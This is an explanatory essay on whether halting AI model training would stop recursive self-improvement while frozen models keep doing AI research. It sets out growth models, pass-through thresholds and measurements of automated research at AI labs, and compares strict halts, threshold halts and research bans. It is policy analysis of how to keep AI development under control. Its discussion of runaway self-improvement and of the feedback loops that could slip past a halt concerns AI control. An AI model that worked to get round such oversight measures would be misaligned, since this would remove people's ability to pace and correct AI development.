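# Whether a halt on AI training stops recursive self-improvement while AI research continues

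## How AI research feeds back into AI, and what a training halt would stop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that improves AI, and the improved systems then continue the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and people inside those companies had begun asking for ways to slow the process. One option is a training halt, which would ban training new models but allow existing systems to keep working, including on AI research.

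### Models, weights and scaffolds

The working part of an AI model, such as the ones behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer has the model predict a piece of text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The first large training run of a leading model can take three months or more. Post-training then changes the same model's weights further, through fine-tuning, which is more training on a chosen set of examples, or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights shift to make successful attempts more likely.

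Running a model doesn't change its weights, which the computer only uses to turn input text into output text. A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes any more, though people can still run as many copies at once as their chips can hold. It keeps no memory of earlier work unless something outside the weights stores a record. That record is part of the scaffold, the software around a model, which includes its prompts, tools and memory, and the code that organises its steps or coordinates several copies. With a scaffold, a text-generating model can edit files, start an experiment, read the result and try again.

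An automated researcher is an AI system that does AI research work a skilled human would otherwise do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a paper that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, describes one such project. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and repeated the process. The score measured progress from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not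 carry over cleanly to full-size models.

### Once round the loop

AI research and development, as Toner and colleagues define it, is scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Suppose the improvement is a better way of ordering training data. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. An idea. A researcher, human or AI, suspects that a model could learn the same material with less computing power if it met the data in a different order.
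2. An experiment. Agents write the code, train a few small models with the new order and a few without it, and compare them.
3. A training run. The laboratory builds the change into its next large model, together with other changes that survived testing.
4. A better model. The new weights give more capability than the old ones did, including more capability at research.
5. Redeployment. The laboratory puts the new model to work on research, often before the public sees it, and the next idea comes sooner or is a better one.

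Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) highlights Clark's summary that each Claude could build the next one with no human involved.

A training halt stops the training run, so there is no better model to redeploy. People and existing models can still develop ideas and run whatever experiments the rule allows. Promising changes accumulate, but the models contributing to them keep the weights they had when the halt began. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support for stopping the loop at this step. It reports that the company's research yields its benefits when somebody integrates the winning ideas into a "core training run", and that a failure at any stage can delay the whole loop.

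*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides the mechanism into two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. A training halt leaves the first part in place, as a workforce of fixed ability, and blocks the main route for the second, which is training new models. But some improvements don't require changing the weights. The automated researchers can directly use a better scaffold, or a program that runs the same model at half the cost.

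Both of those are cases of software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and code that give more capability from the same hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because the software loop is fast. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a laboratory can start using a better model for research almost at once. But even an uninterrupted software loop may not accelerate, because ideas get harder to find, experiments use up computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and long training runs take time. Economists use a simple growth model to weigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas against the growth of the workforce, and whether a halt works depends a good deal on what that model implies.

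### Strict halts, threshold halts and bans on research

People who call for a halt to training can mean different rules. A strict halt forbids training new models of any size and changing the weights of existing ones, including by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so every existing model is frozen. A threshold halt forbids only training runs above a stated size, which regulators typically express as a number of arithmetic operations. Laboratories could still train small models, and could still post-train large ones if the rule counts only the new computation and they keep it below the threshold.

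A ban on AI research alone would forbid the search for better methods but not the use of existing ones, so a company could still train a larger model with last year's methods. A training halt would prevent the company from training that model, but its staff and AI agents could keep looking for better methods.

| Activity | Strict halt permits it? | Threshold halt permits it? | Research ban permits it? |
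|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | no | no | yes, by known methods |
| Training small models as experiments | no | yes | no |
| Post-training an existing model | no | yes, below the stated size | yes, by known methods |
| Improving the scaffold of a frozen model | yes | yes | no |
| Running frozen models as automated researchers | yes | yes | no |

A strict halt is harder to separate from a research ban than it appears in the table, because a large share of AI experiments consist of training something. The safety project above involved training, and so does a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model, in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. A strict halt would outlaw both. Automated researchers could still work on theory, write code that nobody may yet use for training, study existing models, and work on scaffolds and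 running costs. A threshold halt would allow almost all ordinary experimental research, but it would also allow a smaller version of the step it is meant to remove.

Real restrictions have so far been narrower than either. For instance, OpenAI's pause in July 2026 stopped reinforcement learning only on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

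A halt stops new automated researchers from being trained, so it matters how good the existing ones are when it starts. Most of the evidence about their ability comes from the AI laboratories themselves.

The broadest measurement is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method in more detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude graded it on a scale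 devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was graded at or above the level where AI collaborates, but none reached full autonomy.

So Claude was grading Claude, and that quarter of the work may not be the most important. But lenient grading alone can't easily explain a rise from 1% to 26% in five months, unless the grading became much more lenient in that time.

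OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour; before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. The agents still need supervision, as people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

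The results in Anthropic's June paper are similarly uneven. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. On the test with the small training program, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but the comparison across models holds. The models' judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models for a better next step. The best model of April 2026 beat the human's choice 64% of the time. On another set of moments, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

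These figures do not measure how much faster AI itself is improving. To estimate that, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. According to a summary by Globaia, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

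*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, where automated research is the plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

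On this evidence, a training halt at the end of 2026 would have left running a very large number of fast, skilled AI research assistants that still depended on people for direction. A halt a year or two later might leave running AI systems that can do research without any direction.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2025, participants at the expert workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report disagreed over whether automated research would speed AI up or level off early. The numbers above did not settle that disagreement, but they led AI companies to consider the question in their own planning. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, and that they expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,100 employees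 of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that Anthropic's proposal was not a genuine call to slow down and that a slowdown had no chance of happening. Favaro and Clark themselves concede that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

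Even if everyone agreed to a halt and kept to it, it is unclear what the halt would achieve. Favaro and Clark write of pausing "frontier AI development" as a whole and do not separate the training of models from the research that feeds it. But a government could stop training and let research continue, and might do so to get the benefits of automated research without runaway improvement. Would freezing the weights of the systems that do AI research be enough to stop their improvements from compounding if the research went on?

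## The argument that researchers who cannot improve cannot compound their progress

The argument that a training halt would stop recursive self-improvement can be explained with compound and simple interest. If a bank adds the interest to an account's balance, the account grows by more each year. If the bank pays the interest into a second account that earns nothing, the total grows by the same amount every year. On this argument, the discoveries automated researchers made during a halt would be like the interest in the second account. They would be first-order gains, meaning improvements that don't make the researchers who found them any more capable.

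### The premises

The argument doesn't seem to have a standard published version. Written out in full, it has five premises, and there is an obvious objection to each except the first.

1. AI research gets harder as it advances. It can therefore speed up by itself only if discoveries add to research effort, which is the total research labour at work: the number of researchers, their speed and their ability combined.
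2. An automated researcher's ability depends on its weights. The objection is that a better scaffold can make an unchanged model a better researcher.
3. Discoveries don't increase the number of automated researchers or their speed. But a program that halves the cost of running a model lets the same chips run twice as many copies.
4. The halt stops every change to weights that would make the researchers more able. This is doubtful for a threshold halt, which permits smaller training runs and some post-training.
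5. Discoveries that nobody may use yet don't matter. Against this, laboratories can store them and use them all at once when training resumes.

If all five premises hold, AI research under a training halt produces only first-order gains, which add up without compounding, and the recursive self-improvement loop stops. Without the fifth premise, the halt might only pause the loop.

Programmers will always find something to improve, so a frozen model will become at least slightly cheaper to run or more useful. The argument therefore also has to hold when there is some feedback, and a loop that passes on only part of each improvement might still accelerate.

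Parts of the argument appear in work written for other purposes. Lermen's *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) argues that automated research is dangerous because better AI speeds up further AI research. It contrasts this with research up to now, in which computing power grew exponentially but human researchers did not become smarter or faster. A training halt would put automated researchers in the same position as those humans. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) finds no strong feedback loop as long as humans do almost all the thinking that improves AI.

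*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is the closest formal counterpart to this argument. It models the whole development system, including any human researchers. Better AI could make later research more productive, but only part of that gain may survive the development pipeline. The paper uses the term "closure" for how fully improvements feed back into development. Even a highly autonomous research system has low closure if its outputs "do not propagate into successor systems", and under a strict halt there are no successor systems.

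The second premise needs care because "self-improvement" has several meanings, as the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) shows: a model revising its own answers, a model training on data it generated, agents rewriting their own code, and systems conducting AI research. A strict halt rules out only the second of these.

### The growth model

Lermen's paper contains the simplest mathematical version of the loop. Research capability C improves at a rate proportional to itself, dC/dt = kC, so it grows exponentially. If the researchers' capability stays at its starting value C₀, the rate is the constant kC₀ and progress is linear. The model leaves out the first premise, that research gets harder.

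Economists include it with what Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call the Jones model. Chan and colleagues use the same model. Let S be the level of software, set to 1 when the halt begins. If S measures training efficiency, then S = 2 means that the best known methods can train a model to a given capability with half the computing power. Let R be research effort, also set to 1 at the start. Then:

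growth rate of S = g₀ · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. It is below 1 when some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, quadrupling S halves the pace.

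The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the loop is closed and research effort rises in step with software, so that R = S. The growth rate is then g₀ · S^(λ−β). If r is above 1 (λ > β), this rate rises as S grows. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows despite the feedback.

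Forethought illustrates an accelerating loop with human population. Growing from 200 million people to 400 million took about 1,100 years, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population included more people who could invent better ways of farming, which fed a still larger population. A training halt resembles a rule that fixes the population but lets people keep inventing. Harvests would improve, but the number of inventors would not grow.

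With R fixed at 1, the equation has an exact solution:

S(t) = (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

S keeps rising, but its growth rate is g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t), which falls towards zero. λ does not appear in this formula, so r no longer determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. A field could have very high returns to research effort and still slow down under a halt, because the effort isn't growing.

This argument requires β to be above zero. If ideas didn't get harder to find, each discovery would multiply the value of the ones before it, and a fixed group of researchers who never improved could sustain exponential growth forever. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that ideas do get harder to find in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour.

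### A worked example

This example uses the illustrative values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which make r = 1.2, and g₀ = 11 a year. Growth rates in the model are continuous, so software that improves threefold in a year has a rate of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Ho and Whitfill use this rate for recent progress in language models. The starting rate of 11 is ten times that, so the example describes a halt that begins when automated researchers have already made software progress ten times as fast.

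That goes well beyond the rough doubling METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, but it isn't absurd for a later date. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the companies now employ thousands.

The table gives values of S for three cases. In the first, a halt prevents the automated researchers from improving. In the second, there is no halt, and every three months the laboratory replaces its researchers with a new model that uses every method found so far. In the third, the researchers improve continuously.

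| Time since start | Researchers fixed | New researchers every three months | Continuous loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.6 | 5.6 | 25 |
| 6 months | 14 | 39 | 2,900 |
| 9 months | 26 | 350 | 37 million |
| 12 months | 42 | 4,200 | no finite value |

In the continuous loop, the first doubling takes about three weeks and each later one takes 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and S diverges after about 11 months. The divergence shows only that nothing in the equation would slow the loop. Chan and colleagues note that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so the model breaks down before S becomes infinite.

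The middle column is probably a better guide to what a halt would prevent. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how a laboratory's debugging loops close quickly, because they work on components that take little compute, while the loop that passes through the first large training run closes only a few times per project. This delay changes the numbers greatly, and S stays finite. Even so, after a year the laboratory with new researchers is a hundred times ahead of the one whose researchers stay fixed, so the case for doing without a halt still fails.

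The fixed researchers still bring software to 42 after one year and about 306 after three. At the old pace of threefold a year, software would take 3.4 years to reach 42 and 5.2 years to reach 306. So the first year of the halt yields more than three years' worth of discoveries, and the next two years yield less than two years' worth. Each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. After about 20 months, progress is slower than it was before automation, even though the same enormous workforce is still working.

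Under a strict halt, S measures how much training methods have improved, not how capable the models in use are. A value of 42 means that someone could now train a model as good as the existing ones with 1/42 of the computing power. The halt forbids training it, so people still run the same models as on the first day. Even 42 is a high estimate, because the equation assumes that research stays as productive as before, and a strict halt would forbid most of the experiments that test new training methods.

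The example also holds R constant. If companies keep buying chips during the halt and run more copies on them, R rises and S rises faster. That growth would come from outside the loop, like a bank customer depositing more money each month, and would continue only as long as companies kept buying chips.

### How large the returns to research effort are

Whether there is a runaway loop for a halt to stop depends on r. Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and an earlier estimate of average growth in software efficiency as the output. They then worked out which values of r best explained that output given that effort.

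The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.1 to 3.2, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include 1.

Ho and Whitfill say that paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models depend heavily on ideas from other fields, and a count of language papers misses that work. Residual connections, for example, are a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision. So they also tried a method based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. Weighting computing at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, gives research inputs that grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, and dividing that by the growth in inputs puts r just below 1.

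Both methods assume that software progressed at a constant rate, but the evidence for this is weak. Both also apply a model that economists built for a whole economy, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. The workforce in question might grow a thousandfold. The model has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes. It also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, which may understate what one exceptional researcher adds.

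The most serious correction is for computing power, because the historical estimates come from years when computing for experiments grew along with the staff. In a loop that runs on software alone, research labour grows while the hardware stays fixed. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input and labour can only partly replace it, the effective r is a third of the estimate, and Ho and Whitfill's figures all fall below 1. Chan and colleagues agree that growth in computing biases the estimates upwards, but they also list reasons why r might be higher than it looks. For example, the estimates omit gains from post-training and scaffolds, and researchers may learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments.

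In a research note it calls rough, Forethought collects other figures: about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming. It cites an overall estimate for AI software of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop alone would drive acceleration at about 50%. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which doesn't rule out either answer.

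If the central estimates are right, progress is much faster when the researchers improve too. Averaging over the three fields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume full automation, no shortage of computing or data, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start and software is about 500 times better. With the same exponents and a similar starting pace, researchers who stayed fixed would make it only three to four times better in those 17 months.

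The size of the first-order gains is very uncertain because, for an open loop, it depends on β rather than on the ratio of λ to β. With β = 1.01 in the worked example, the fixed researchers reach 12 after one year instead of 42, and 33 after three years instead of 306. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data can't pin down λ and β separately, and they hope only that the ratio is reasonably reliable. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which they call unrealistic.

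Estimates of r are also hard to apply to a halt. Chan and colleagues close the loop in their model by assuming that research effort is proportional to software quality, and they justify this in two ways. If software progress reduces the compute needed to run models, the same chips can run more AI researchers. If it makes training more efficient, the same chips can train more capable researchers. A strict halt blocks only the second gain. But the existing estimates of r measure progress in training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the returns are similar for running efficiency. The published estimates therefore provide little evidence about the part of the loop that would survive a halt.

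### If the loop is weak anyway

A halt on training can't stop recursive self-improvement if AI progress was never going to accelerate. Chan and colleagues think an explosion is possible but consider the obstacles to it unsettled. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce one if the computing used for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether it does. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but this may not work as well in biology. There is little evidence on which research tasks will resist automation.

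*Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement: the loop must be closed, each new model must bring larger improvements than the last, and the process must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

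One source of friction is that agents do best on narrow targets, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. An agent can reduce a model's error on a test by trying thousands of small changes, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

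Another is that each additional agent adds less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day, and Lambert expects models to run into the same problem when they direct other models. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job can't be split up, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times faster. Companies also have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, and people continue to make those decisions.

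The evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. In their project on supervising stronger models, Anthropic's agents worked more independently than Lambert's account suggests they would. But they were pursuing a single score, and the difficulty of transferring the result to full-size models fits the gap Lambert describes. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic is also inconclusive, because a one-time doubling from AI assistance, with no further gains, would look the same at that point as a loop that was about to accelerate.

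*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is less committed. It says that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, partly because people can't scale up good enough evaluations of new systems fast enough, or that the resources needed to keep the loop going might grow explosively. It proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which no one has found yet but which would let researchers predict the course of the loop from measurements.

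If the sceptics are right, AI might only double the old pace, so that g₀ = 2.2, and r might be 0.4, Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate after the correction for computing power. With β still at 0.5, S would reach 5.4 after one year and 38 after three in a closed loop, compared with 4.4 and 18 with fixed researchers. The feedback is too weak to make progress accelerate and makes little difference in the first year, but it about doubles S by the end of the third. A halt would therefore slow discovery even under these assumptions.

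A strict halt would have a much larger effect on what people can use. If the loop is weak, a halt would stop laboratories from releasing better models at a fairly steady rate. It would work as an ordinary delay, and its benefit would be time to prepare for systems that were coming gradually anyway. A government that wanted only to prevent an explosion would have given up several years of better models for nothing, since no explosion was on the way.

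## How much improvement must get past the halt for the loop to survive

Some improvements would still reach frozen models under a strict halt, so whether the loop survives depends on how large those improvements are compared with the rising difficulty of research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the comparison with a small example. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling takes three papers and, on the same pattern, the one after that takes 4.5. But the number of researchers doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and progress accelerates.

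Now suppose that a halt lets only part of each improvement reach the researchers, so that doubling the efficiency gives 41% more of them instead of 100%. The same papers now take 2 months, then 2.1, then 2.25. The number of researchers still grows, but too slowly to make up for the work getting harder. With 50% more researchers per doubling, the growth would exactly offset the added difficulty, and every doubling would take 2 months.

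### The threshold

The pass-through, φ (phi), measures how much software progress reaches the researchers in use during a halt. Each doubling of software (S) multiplies research effort (R) by 2^φ, so R = S^φ. Research effort stays fixed if φ = 0 and rises in proportion to software if φ = 1, as it does in a closed loop. The 41% in the example corresponds to φ = 0.5.

Here S has to count all software progress, including what a frozen model can't use. Suppose a few months of research make training models 1.7 times as efficient and running them 1.2 times as efficient. The two gains together roughly double S, but a frozen model benefits only from the 1.2-fold gain in running efficiency, so φ is about 0.26.

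Putting S^φ in place of R in the growth model gives:

growth rate of S = g₀ · S^(φλ−β)

The rate rises with S only if φλ > β. Dividing both sides by λ gives φ > β/λ, or φ > 1/r. For the central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, the threshold is between about 0.53 and 0.83. Ho and Whitfill's wider interval for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, gives a threshold between 0.31 and 0.91. If r is below 1, the threshold is above 1, and even a closed loop doesn't reach it.

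This rule is arithmetic from the standard model, not a published finding about training halts. The nearest published result is for an uninterrupted loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress sustains its own acceleration if r × φ is greater than 1. Here φ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, multiplied by the percentage by which capabilities rise when training efficiency rises by 1%.

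They also attempt a rough calibration, setting r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests, each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the increase at about 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. That makes φ about 0.6, but it would need to be 1. If r were 1.9, a φ of 0.6 would be just above the threshold, so the result depends as much on r as on φ.

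The 0.6 estimate applies when laboratories keep training new models. It measures gains from better training, which a strict halt would remove. A strict halt would still allow reductions in the cost of running a model, but the estimate doesn't include them.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a threshold of the same kind, 𝓡 = χa/σ > 1. The paper's measure of closure, χ, has the same role as φ. The term a is how much an improvement would raise research productivity if closure were complete, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

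### Below the threshold

Below the threshold, progress is faster than with fixed researchers, but it still slows down. The table continues the earlier worked example, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a starting pace ten times the old one. Since r is 1.2, the threshold is 0.83. The research effort column shows what people would notice during the halt.

| φ | Software (S) after one year | Research effort (R) after one year | Each doubling compared with the last | Pace falls below the old one after |
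|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 1 | 41% longer | 1.6 years |
| 0.25 | 91 | 3 | 27% longer | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 340 | 18 | 15% longer | 4.1 years |
| 0.75 | 6,400 | 720 | 4% longer | 16 years |
| 0.83 | 60,000 | 9,600 | the same | never |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value | 7% shorter | never |

Software progress changes gradually as φ crosses the threshold of 0.83. A halt that leaves φ at 0.75 formally breaks the loop, since each doubling takes longer than the one before. But it still allows about 150 times as much software progress in the first year as a halt with fixed researchers, and in practice this would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth. At 0.25, the leak roughly doubles the first year's progress. A government designing a halt would therefore want φ to be well below the threshold.

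Progress that is slowing down can still be fast by ordinary standards. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the loop is closed but r is only 0.7. The first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this very roughly with the yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems at the time from software, hardware and spending combined. Because this improvement would happen when AI could already do all AI research, Forethought advises anyone planning a pause around that time to allow for it.

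### Training as a delay

Training matters to the loop not only through pass-through but also because it takes time, which has been studied more. In March 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimated how much the need to train each new generation of models would slow a software intelligence explosion. His rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, uses a short theoretical argument and two spreadsheets.

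The theoretical argument depends on how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Davidson's rough estimate is five if training time is ignored, though it could be as low as two or above ten. When each cycle includes retraining, the pace doubles only if the research and the training run each take half as long. Five doublings of software double the speed of the research, and the laboratory uses a sixth to train an equally capable model with half the computation, in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, two are needed with it.

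Both spreadsheets start when a laboratory has just trained an AI that can do all AI research. The training run took 100 days and 10^29 arithmetic operations, and the computing power it used is now free for other uses. Software efficiency doubles about every month at first, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

In the spreadsheet without retraining, all the computing goes into finding better algorithms, and every discovery immediately makes the existing AI more productive. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half goes into research and half into training the AI further with the latest methods. Its productivity rises with the total training it has had, counting each operation for more as the methods improve. This takes a while to matter, because the first run was so large. After 60 days the total is only 1.6 times its starting value, and after 100 days it is 2.5 times. (For day 200 the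 note gives two incompatible figures, 13 times and 100 times.)

The results show the number of months until software reaches infinity in the model. The columns also differ in starting speed, which is highest in the last column.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | 4.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retraining | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| With retraining, first run of 100 days | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
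| With retraining, first run of 30 days | 16 | 10 | not given | 3.2 |

When three doublings double the pace, the explosion takes about 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first run lasted 100 days and 10 months if it lasted 30. Retraining therefore makes the explosion two to three times as long, compared with 20% longer in the theoretical argument. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of training runs at the start. The theoretical argument assumes that laboratories have been shortening their runs as progress sped up. The spreadsheet with the 100-day run assumes that automation arrives suddenly, when training still takes as long as it did in 2025.

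### Why a ban differs from a long delay

Davidson doesn't discuss a ban on training. In his model, a ban would be an endless delay, in which the next model never arrives and no explosion happens by that route. A ban could therefore block an explosion even though the need to retrain doesn't, because better algorithms shorten training runs but don't shorten a ban.

The spreadsheet without retraining shows an explosion within five months, but it isn't a forecast for a halt because it assumes that every discovery reaches existing models immediately and in full (φ = 1). Davidson considers this assumption appropriate for better prompts, better tool use and lower running costs, and perhaps for fine-tuning, which a strict halt would forbid. A new method for the first large training run would not improve a frozen model. Yet both spreadsheets use the same values for how fast software improves and how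 quickly that progress accelerates.

Lowering φ can matter much more than a delay. In the growth model, the pace doubles after 1/(φλ−β) software doublings. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, this is 2.6 doublings when φ is 1. By Davidson's argument, retraining would add one more. Reducing φ to 0.8 raises the number to about 9, and if φ is below 0.72, the pace never doubles.

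Two theoretical papers help separate the effects of delay and pass-through. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop. If the generation time is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round adds. For that, the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the delay τ affects how fast improvements amplify one another, but not whether they do. The rate of amplification can't exceed ln(𝓡)/τ, no matter how much research the laboratories do, so it falls to zero if the delay is endless.

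In Ord's analysis, improving the first large training run takes months, but redesigning a scaffold can take seconds. A training halt would therefore remove a slow loop and leave some very quick ones. If the quick loops alone raised φ above the threshold, the acceleration could be faster than the one the halt was meant to prevent.

Ord doubts that this would happen. The quick loops involve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold around the same model seems to him "very unlikely to take off towards infinity". This is a judgement, not a result of his mathematics, but it seems reasonable to compare any claim of a runaway scaffold with it.

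### What is uncertain about φ

Nobody has measured φ for a frozen model. Even for the uninterrupted loop, METR (2026), commenting on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, calls the effect of model capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. Most of the evidence comes from people's own reports of how much more productive AI makes them, which range from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to about 4 times in Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model. Data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers would allow a more direct estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data. A laboratory could learn more by keeping one model's weights fixed for several months, giving it every improvement that a halt would permit, and tracking its research output.

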